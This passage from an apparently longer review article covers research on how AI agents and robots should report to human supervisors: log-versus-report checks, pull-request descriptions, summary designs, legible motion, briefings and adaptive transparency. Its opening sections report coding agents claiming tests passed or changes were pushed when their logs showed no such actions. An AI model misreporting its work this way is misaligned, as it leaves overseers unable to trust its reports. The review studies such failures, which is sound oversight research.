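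Leaving out ten actions in eleven can be acceptable, since a reader may not care which files the agent opened. The information bottleneck principle implies that a report should keep whatever predicts whether the work is right, and the reports look weaker by that standard. About a third of their claims concerned outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log showed that it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such action.

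Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the logs for only 36. These figures don't show how many claims are false overall, because the researchers picked the 99 to cover the different verdicts of an automated check, and an action missing from the log might have happened elsewhere. The automated check, a language model, accepted 66 of the same claims. Because it was so much more lenient than the human reader, the researchers drew no conclusion from it about how often reports are wrong. A team that uses one AI model to check another's reports could have the same problem.

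Reports also resembled the original plan more closely the further agents had strayed from it. When agents had followed the plan, reports tended to fit the log better. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this by turning each plan, log and report into a sequence of basic action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. A reader who compares a report with the plan may therefore find that they agree even though the agent did something else.

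Agents' reports look more reliable when researchers check them only against the finished code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes, each with a description for reviewers) from five agents. An automatic score flagged 1.7 percent of the descriptions as clearly not matching the code. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot.

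In a hand-checked sample, about a quarter of the descriptions the score flagged were not clear mismatches, and it missed 45 percent of the real ones. If those proportions held everywhere, the true rate of mismatches would be about 2.4 percent. Among 432 descriptions that human readers judged partly or wholly wrong, 45 percent claimed changes that the agent had not made, and 22 percent left out significant changes.

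Reviewers accepted 28 percent of the pull requests with flagged descriptions, compared with 80 percent of the others. They may have noticed the mismatches, but some of the flagged requests were probably unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains any code changes.

Two other studies of pull requests found that agents describe their code about as well as people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports an average similarity between description and code of 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people on one measure. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents were slightly better than people at describing single steps (0.72 versus 0.68) but slightly worse at summarizing a whole pull request (0.86 versus 0.88).

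These results are compatible with the unsupported claims about tests. A description can match the code in topic and vocabulary, list every change correctly, and still be wrong about whether anyone tested the code. Reviewers can check the list of changes against the code, but to check the claim about testing they need the log or must run the tests again.

### What do readers of summaries miss?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran three tasks at once and could read a running account of the agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong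 answer, most often because the agent failed to find the price for children and estimated it. Only half of the participants who got such an estimate noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary for finished tasks. People had to judge whether the agent's answer was right, and could also open the full record.

| Summary | Wrong answers people judged correctly | All answers people judged correctly | Average time |
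|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 57% | 390 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements, with a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart made this mistake easy to make, because a sequence of steps can be sensible even when one of the steps went wrong. The checklist directed people's attention to whether the answer met the request, and the assumptions showed them which of the agent's choices they might have made differently. Participants also valued seeing what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed steps leaves out.

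But the three summaries came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference in accuracy. People also took over two minutes longer with the most accurate summary. They often went back to the full record because the checklist included too little about how the agent had reached its answer.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist and assumptions to the full record and compared this design with the record alone. Participants had about five minutes per task. They judged 77 percent of the answers correctly with the new design and 73 percent with the record alone, a difference of two answers out of 48. With the new design, they took less time to catch an error (230 seconds, compared with 271), but when they missed one, they were more confident in their wrong judgment (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6).

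The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a tick. A summary built from the agent's beliefs repeats its mistakes in a form that is easier to trust, as happened with the frozen lake.

Other tests have had better results. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' *From Review to Reuse* (2026), 20 people reviewed finished tasks that contained errors, some caused by the agent and some by the original instructions. They understood the work better and found more errors when they had an interactive graph of its steps. This doesn't necessarily contradict the flowchart's poor result, because Wu and colleagues compared having the graph with not having it, while the flowchart did worse than other summaries of the same kind of work. The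 reviewers succeeded mainly when they checked several sources of evidence against each other, so the graph probably helped most by showing them where to look.

*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test in which eight people answered 93 percent of questions about an agent's work correctly with a structured display and 80 percent with a standard one. The questions covered topics such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. These participants were given the questions, but a reviewer of real work also has to notice that there is something to ask. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had that harder task, which may be why a better layout improved their accuracy so little.

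### Can predictable behaviour replace some messages?

An agent has less to explain if it does what people expect. For example, an experienced supervisor learns almost nothing from a message that drone 3 has gone north as usual. If the drone always took the expected route, it would have nothing to report about that choice.

The expected action may not be the best one, though. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) developed a planning method that lets an agent weigh behaving as people expect against doing something else and explaining it. According to *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the agent adds the cost of the plan, the cost of communicating an explanation, and a penalty for how unexpected the plan still seems afterwards, then picks the combination with the lowest total.

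Suppose an unusual route would save drone 3 a minute of flying, but the supervisor needs 15 seconds to read the reason for it. If the explanation removes all the surprise, the route is worth taking only when a second of the supervisor's attention is worth less than four seconds of flight. That may be the case on a quiet afternoon, but not when all six drones need attention. To make this choice, the agent needs a good estimate of what the supervisor expects. If the estimate is wrong, the supervisor could get a surprising route with no explanation.

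An agent can also show its goal through its movements. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Legible Shared Autonomy* with a robot arm for people who have difficulty moving their own arms. The user steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. If a tissue and a cup lie in almost the same direction, the shortest path towards the tissue looks like a path towards the cup. The user can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly, so they keep steering even when they could let go.

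Liu and colleagues had the robot choose movements that distinguished between the two possible targets, a tissue and a cup. For each possible movement, it compared how likely a person would be to move that way when reaching for the tissue and when reaching for the cup. It then balanced clarity against progress towards the target. When it was unsure of the user's goal, it left them more control.

Twenty people tested the method in a simulation, and 15 tested it with a real robot arm. Compared with ordinary assistance, the clearer movements significantly improved people's understanding of what the robot had inferred they wanted, and reduced their steering effort. Users were already watching the arm, so they didn't have to look away from the task to read a message.

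The arm had to show only which of a few objects it was heading for. A drone could turn early and sharply to show that it was going north, but the supervisor couldn't learn from its path that the fog report was an hour old. Software agents have no visible movements, so their closest equivalent may be keeping to the plan the user approved. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents dropped 28 percent of their planned steps on average. An agent could keep its reports short by announcing only its departures from the plan, provided it recorded them accurately.

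Predictable behaviour doesn't help people notice a fault that leaves the behaviour unchanged. If drone 3 takes its usual route north with a fuel gauge that reads too high, the supervisor will see what they expected until the drone runs out of fuel.

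## Can the information be given at a better time?

An agent that can't shorten a message any further may still be able to give some of it when the person is less busy. The supervisor of the six drones has twelve seconds to judge a detour, but may have had an hour for a briefing that morning and may have time to review the mission that evening.

### Explaining before and after the task

In a 2021 chapter on working with automation over its whole life cycle, the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller argued that much of the explaining should happen before a task, in training, planning and briefings, or after it, in debriefings. His reason was that people hand work to an agent to save effort. If they have to follow the agent's reasoning while it works, they use up much of the effort they saved, often when they have the least to spare.

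*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) builds on this argument. It divides work with an agent into training, which happens once, and a cycle of briefing, task and debriefing, which repeats with every mission. Its example is an Air Force system that recommends ways to stop small drones and, under certain conditions, can act by itself. This confuses operators who don't know the conditions, but training could teach them. An operator who has learned which actions the rules allow in each zone around the base can often tell from a drone's position why the system acted, so the screen only has to show explanations for the exceptions.

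A briefing can be worthwhile even if it adds to the total amount of reading. Suppose a 300-word briefing takes 75 seconds to read and cuts 10 words, or 2.5 seconds, from each later message. It would take 30 messages to save as much time as the supervisor spent reading the briefing. But the briefing could be worthwhile on a mission with only five messages, because the supervisor can easily spare 75 seconds before take-off, while 2.5 seconds is a fifth of the time available for a veto.

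Some evidence from earlier experiments supports giving people information sooner. In Das and colleagues' drone-monitoring task, people with the ordinary voice assistant caught more problems after a full briefing than after a thin one. In Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg's ship experiment, an explanation before the task helped, but confidence estimates during the task didn't. The second result is weaker evidence about timing, because the two messages also differed in content.

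Training can also teach people what a piece of information means, which they may not learn from having extra seconds during the task. Wright and colleagues' participants made worse decisions when they saw the age of a report, perhaps because they couldn't interpret it. An instructor could take ten minutes to explain what people can and can't conclude from an hour-old fog report.

Barber and colleagues propose an experiment to find out which phase matters most. One group would get explanations in all four phases and another in none. Each of the other four groups would go without them in one phase. Repeating the missions would show whether trust and reliance change as people gain experience. They report no results.

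### What has to arrive during the task

A briefing before take-off could replace only 15 of the 70 words in the message about drone 3, the ones about the thermal camera. The other 55 are about the fog, the new route, the delay and the fuel, which nobody knew about in the morning. At four words per second, the briefing would cut reading time from 17.5 seconds to just under 14. That is still more than twelve seconds, even for a supervisor with nothing else to do, so the agent would also have to shorten the message.

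Barber and colleagues faced the same limit when they planned their experiment. They could add explanations to the task phase, but they couldn't remove all information from it, because operators need to know something about what the system is doing to do their own job. Information about the current situation can't be given in a briefing beforehand, and it comes too late in a debriefing.

The National Academies committee similarly expects people in fast-moving situations to base their decisions mainly on the live display. It expects explanations mostly to improve people's mental model, their working idea of how the agent behaves, which would help them understand later situations. This is the committee's opinion. If it is right, a study that measures only the decision an explanation accompanies could miss much of the explanation's benefit.

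Agents that learn complicate this division. According to the National Academies, some researchers think that what people learn about such agents in training will become outdated, so live displays will become more important. Others, including Miller, think people on a demanding mission are too busy to evaluate an agent and have to do it beforehand or afterwards.

Which side is right may depend on how fast the agent changes. If drone 3's software is updated once a month, the next briefing can cover the update. If, during a flight, the software changes how it chooses routes, the briefing is out of date before the drone lands, and the supervisor has to learn about the change from a display they have little time to study. The committee calls for research into quick ways to tell people how and when an agent's behaviour has changed.

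### Giving an explanation in parts

An agent can wait to give some reasons until it reaches the step they concern. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to split an explanation into parts and give each one during the task.

Their method compares two descriptions of the task. One is the robot's own, which lists the possible actions, what each requires and what it costs. The other is what the person presumably believes, which has gaps. The robot's plan looks wrong to the person if a cheaper plan would work according to their beliefs. A complete explanation corrects those beliefs until:

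cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest plan

Both costs are those the person would calculate after the corrections. An earlier method found the smallest set of corrections that achieves this, and the robot gave them all before it started. The online method works out what the person expects the robot to do and finds the first step where the robot will do something different. Just before that step, the robot gives only the corrections the person needs to make sense of the step. The method then updates the person's expected plan and looks for the next difference.

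A correction that explains step 8 might make step 3 look wrong in hindsight. The strictest version of the method checks that everything the robot has done so far still makes sense. A second version checks only the next action, assuming that a busy person won't look back. A third allows for several equally good plans and gives no explanation as long as one of them matches the robot's actions. In practice, the strictest version has to prepare every part of the explanation before the robot starts, because a later part can force it to redo an earlier one. It therefore can't explain the robot's response to something unexpected, such as new fog.

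To test the method, Zakershahrak and colleagues had people supervise a simulated Mars rover through 30 actions and flag any that seemed questionable. Only two were wrong. The instructions left out several facts, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate the camera before taking a picture. People also had to solve three spatial puzzles. The researchers excluded those who failed to identify the two wrong actions, which left 94 of the 150 people recruited.

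| How people got the explanation | Average corrections per part | Actions judged correctly | Actions flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, before the start | 5 | 80% | 7.3 |
| Split at random | 1 | 75% | 8.8 |
| Online, all past actions make sense | 1.5 | 86% | 5.3 |
| Online, next action makes sense | 1.25 | 85% | 5.3 |
| Online, one good plan matches | 1 | 87% | 4.9 |

All three online versions led to better judgments than giving everything at once, and people rated them as less work. The differences between the three were not significant. Zakershahrak and colleagues suggest that the size of the parts mattered most. But the random split did worse than giving everything at once, even though its parts were as small as those in any other version. Small parts therefore help only if they come at the right time. With the random split, people may have received some reasons several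 steps after the action that had puzzled them.

Participants improved mainly by flagging fewer sensible actions. We can't tell from the study whether giving parts of the information at the right time helps people catch real mistakes, because it excluded participants who had failed to catch them. Participants also had 30 minutes for the whole task, a much looser limit than twelve seconds for each action.

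A follow-up, *Order Matters* (2020), suggests why the order of an explanation's parts matters. In moderately or highly complex tasks, people revise their idea of the plan during the explanation, so each part has to make sense by itself. If the first message is "drone 3 is leaving the search area" and the second is "drone 5 is taking over", a quick supervisor may cancel the move before the second arrives.

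### Should people have to ask?

An agent can also leave the timing to the person by explaining only on request. *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a partly collapsed building simulated in Minecraft. Each of 60 participants watched a robot's video feed and marked victims, blocked passages and new openings on a map. They could send text messages to the robot, but a trained researcher secretly controlled it and chose its answers from a script.

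Each participant did two 20-minute missions. Each mission had four blockages and four openings that could make the robot depart from its planned route. The robot explained these departures without being asked in one group, only on request in a second, and never in a third. Chiou and colleagues added a fourth group after a pilot test in which most people never asked the robot for information. In this group, the robot again explained only on request, but participants had started their training session by asking it a question.

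The training led people to ask more questions, but mostly about the robot's location and progress. They didn't ask for reasons any more than the untrained group did. Asking also takes effort, and Chiou and colleagues count at least five steps: working out what is missing, wording the question, sending it, watching for the answer and taking it in. If the robot sends the information unasked, the person only has to do the last two.

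The strategy had no significant overall effect on the number of victims people marked correctly, map accuracy, trust or workload. In one pairwise comparison, people who got explanations without asking drew more accurate maps than those trained to ask questions. Chiou and colleagues conclude that the best approach combines a moderate number of explanations with a robot that offers information without being asked.

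That conclusion rests mostly on a statistical link, across all participants, between the number of explanations and the results. People partly determined that number by asking, so the link doesn't show that a moderate number caused better results. The count also included only answers to "why" questions, not explanations the robot volunteered. A designer therefore can't use the finding to set how often a robot should explain unasked.

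The explanations may have added little anyway, since participants could often see a blocked corridor on the video. Drone 3's supervisor can't see the fog report, so an explanation could help more there. But a supervisor who has to request it must first suspect that something is odd, then use part of the twelve seconds to ask.

### Estimating when a person needs more

An agent might instead work out from a person's behaviour how much to show them. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built such a system for a simulated search of 15 buildings. Before each search, a robot reported whether there were gunmen inside and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone wearing light armour who met gunmen was injured and lost another 20 seconds. Gunmen were equally likely to be present or absent,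 and the robot was right 70 percent of the time.

With these numbers, people shouldn't simply trust the robot when it reports an empty building. There is still a 30 percent chance of gunmen, so light armour takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who always wore heavy armour would finish sooner than someone who always followed the robot. To finish even sooner, people have to notice which reports are wrong.

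The robot could give them three amounts of information to go on. At the lowest level of transparency, it showed only its report and recommendation. The middle level added a bar for the danger its sensors had measured, and the highest also added seven thermal images from inside the building. The system chose a level for each building in a loop:

1. It records whether the person followed the last recommendation and how long they took to decide.
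2. From this, it updates two probabilities: that the person's trust is high, and that their workload is high. Agreement counts as a sign of trust, and a slow response as a sign of workload.
3. It combines these estimates with the robot's new recommendation and whether the last one was right, then picks the level of transparency with the best expected result.
4. The person sees the report at that level and decides, and the system returns to step 1.

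The designer determines what counts as the best result by choosing a weight, ζ, between 0 and 1:

total score = ζ × score for the decision + (1 − ζ) × score for speed

At 0.5, the system never showed the thermal images, because studying them took too long. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when it estimated that the person's trust was almost certainly high, so that the person would check the images themselves before accepting a wrong report.

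Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people who had used each fixed level for one mission. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the robot 98 percent of the time and people with low trust reject its advice more than 99 percent of the time, so the trust estimate measures little more than whether people agree with the robot. Slow answers are an ambiguous sign of workload. If the system mistakes careful reading for overload, it may take away the images from someone who is using them well.

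Two more experiments, with 100 and 97 people, tested the complete loop. Among the fixed settings, the highest transparency led to the best decisions and the slowest responses. The three adaptive settings fell between the lowest and highest fixed levels on both measures. At a weight of 0.91, people made better decisions than with the fixed middle level but took longer.

The designer can thus choose a balance between accuracy and speed, but in these experiments adapting the display didn't achieve the best accuracy and the best speed together. A robot that showed the images for a random selection of buildings would probably also fall in between. Akash and colleagues didn't compare the adaptive robot with one that shows the images equally often but at random, so we can't tell whether the estimates of trust and workload add anything. They do point out that their model is based on missions with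 a fixed display, so it ignores any effect of changing the display from one building to the next.

### A robot with simpler rules

A robot can also adjust its messages without estimating anyone's state of mind. In 2022, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people work online with a simulated rescue robot. They had ten minutes to find eight victims and bring them to a drop zone in a set order. Each person worked with one of four versions of the robot:

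- The silent robot sent messages only when it needed help.
- The transparent robot also announced its actions and what it had found.
- The explaining robot added reasons, for example that it was heading for the closest area nobody had searched.
- The adaptive robot usually gave a reason once and left it out the next time. With less than five minutes left, it sent only the most important messages.

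Everyone did the task twice. In one round, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot needed help with some of them. The researchers paused each round twice to ask the person what the robot was doing and had done.

| Robot | Correct answers, separate victims | Correct answers, shared victims | Workload out of 100, separate victims | Workload out of 100, shared victims |
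|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% | 39 | 45 |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% | 35 | 39 |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% | 30 | 37 |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% | 34 | 37 |

When the victims were separate, people knew significantly more about each of the three communicating robots than about the silent one. When they shared the victims, only the explaining robot had a significant advantage over the silent one. People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one, but the type of robot had no significant effect on workload or on how well the team did.

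The adaptive robot didn't differ significantly from the explaining robot on any measure. It scored higher than the transparent robot only on reliance, the share of victims people found first but left for the robot to rescue. More reliance isn't necessarily better, though it can save the team from doing the same work twice.

These results are mildly encouraging because the adaptive robot left out repeated reasons without an obvious loss of awareness. But each group had only 18 people, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed. The task was also a poor test of whether adapting relieves overload, because people rated their workload at only 30 to 37 out of 100 even with full explanations. A fairer test would use a task that overloads people, like Bond and colleagues' fishing game.

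Verhagen's 2026 thesis adds a trial of a real robot for exploring smoke-filled buildings. The robot suggests three destinations, explains them and drives to the one its operator picks. Four people operated it and also drove a robot by joystick. With the suggestions, they typically crashed less (a median of 0.5 crashes compared with 3) but explored fewer rooms (38 percent compared with 88 percent). Three of the four said the system took practice but became easy to use.

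Another 26 people, who only watched videos of both systems, estimated that the operator's workload was higher with the suggestions (50 out of 100) than with the joystick (39). Six thought the joystick would make it easier to stay aware of the situation, because the other system presented more information and needed more interaction. People who had used the system with suggestions were more positive about it, which fits the idea that practice makes a full display easier to handle. However, they had also struggled with the joystick, which looked easy on video.

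### Letting people choose the amount

In a 2025 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, letting users choose how much transparency they got worked no better than a fixed setting.

Choosing a setting takes attention, and people may choose badly. Most students in Short's snow experiments liked extra data that didn't help them. Barber and colleagues warn that user control could make misplaced trust worse. For example, a supervisor who trusts the drones too much might turn off the explanations that would have revealed a mistake.

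One of the four operators in Verhagen's trial suggested choosing once, before the work starts, what information to show. Operators would then choose while they had time to think. But a setting that suits a quiet period may show too much when all six drones change route at once. The National Academies committee lists it as an open question when an agent should adjust its explanations automatically and when the user should do it.

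### A theory of when to hold back

*The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (Margondai and Mouloua, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of why the same explanation can help a person at one moment and harm them at another. In this theory, an explanation takes mental effort, partly because it makes people question their own judgment. When the effort exceeds what their working memory can handle, they feel less in control of their decisions and eventually stop engaging with the AI system.

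Margondai and Mouloua compare this sense of control to a battery that explanations drain. Apart from random ups and downs, it changes at this rate:

rate of change = 0.10 − 0.05 × I − 0.01 × I²

Here I is the amount of information, on a scale from 0 to 5. When I is 1, the rate is 0.04, so the sense of control grows slowly. When I is 4, the rate is −0.26, so the sense of control shrinks quickly. It stays steady when I is about 1.5. A person disengages when their sense of control falls below a limit, which is lower for people with a larger working memory.

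From this, they derive a threshold rule. An agent should give information while the person's sense of control is high and they have taken in little so far, and withhold it when their sense of control is low and the load has built up. The theory's simulations compare this rule with two fixed policies:

| Policy | Decision quality | People who disengage |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 7.8 | 47% |
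| As much information as possible | 6.4 | 96% |
| No information | 4.1 | 10% |

These results come from simulations without human participants. Margondai and Mouloua took some of the model's values from earlier research on working memory and motivation, and chose others so that the model would show a benefit from moderate information and harm from too much. They also assumed that decision quality rises and then falls as information increases. The finding that a moderate amount is best therefore largely follows from their own choices. The simulations show that the model behaves as its equations predict, but they provide no evidence that people behave this way.

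The theory makes testable predictions. For example, people who get a lot of information should disengage after about 25 minutes on average, and each extra item they can hold in working memory should add about 8 minutes. Margondai and Mouloua write that tests of several predictions are under way.

Under their theory, people should get more information as a deadline approaches, because time constraints make information more valuable. Verhagen and colleagues' adaptive robot did the opposite and sent fewer messages when time was short. The theory has no term for reading time, which hardly matters in the 100-minute sessions it simulates. But a 20-word sentence takes five seconds to read, so if drone 3's supervisor has four seconds left when a new one appears, the drone turns before they finish reading.
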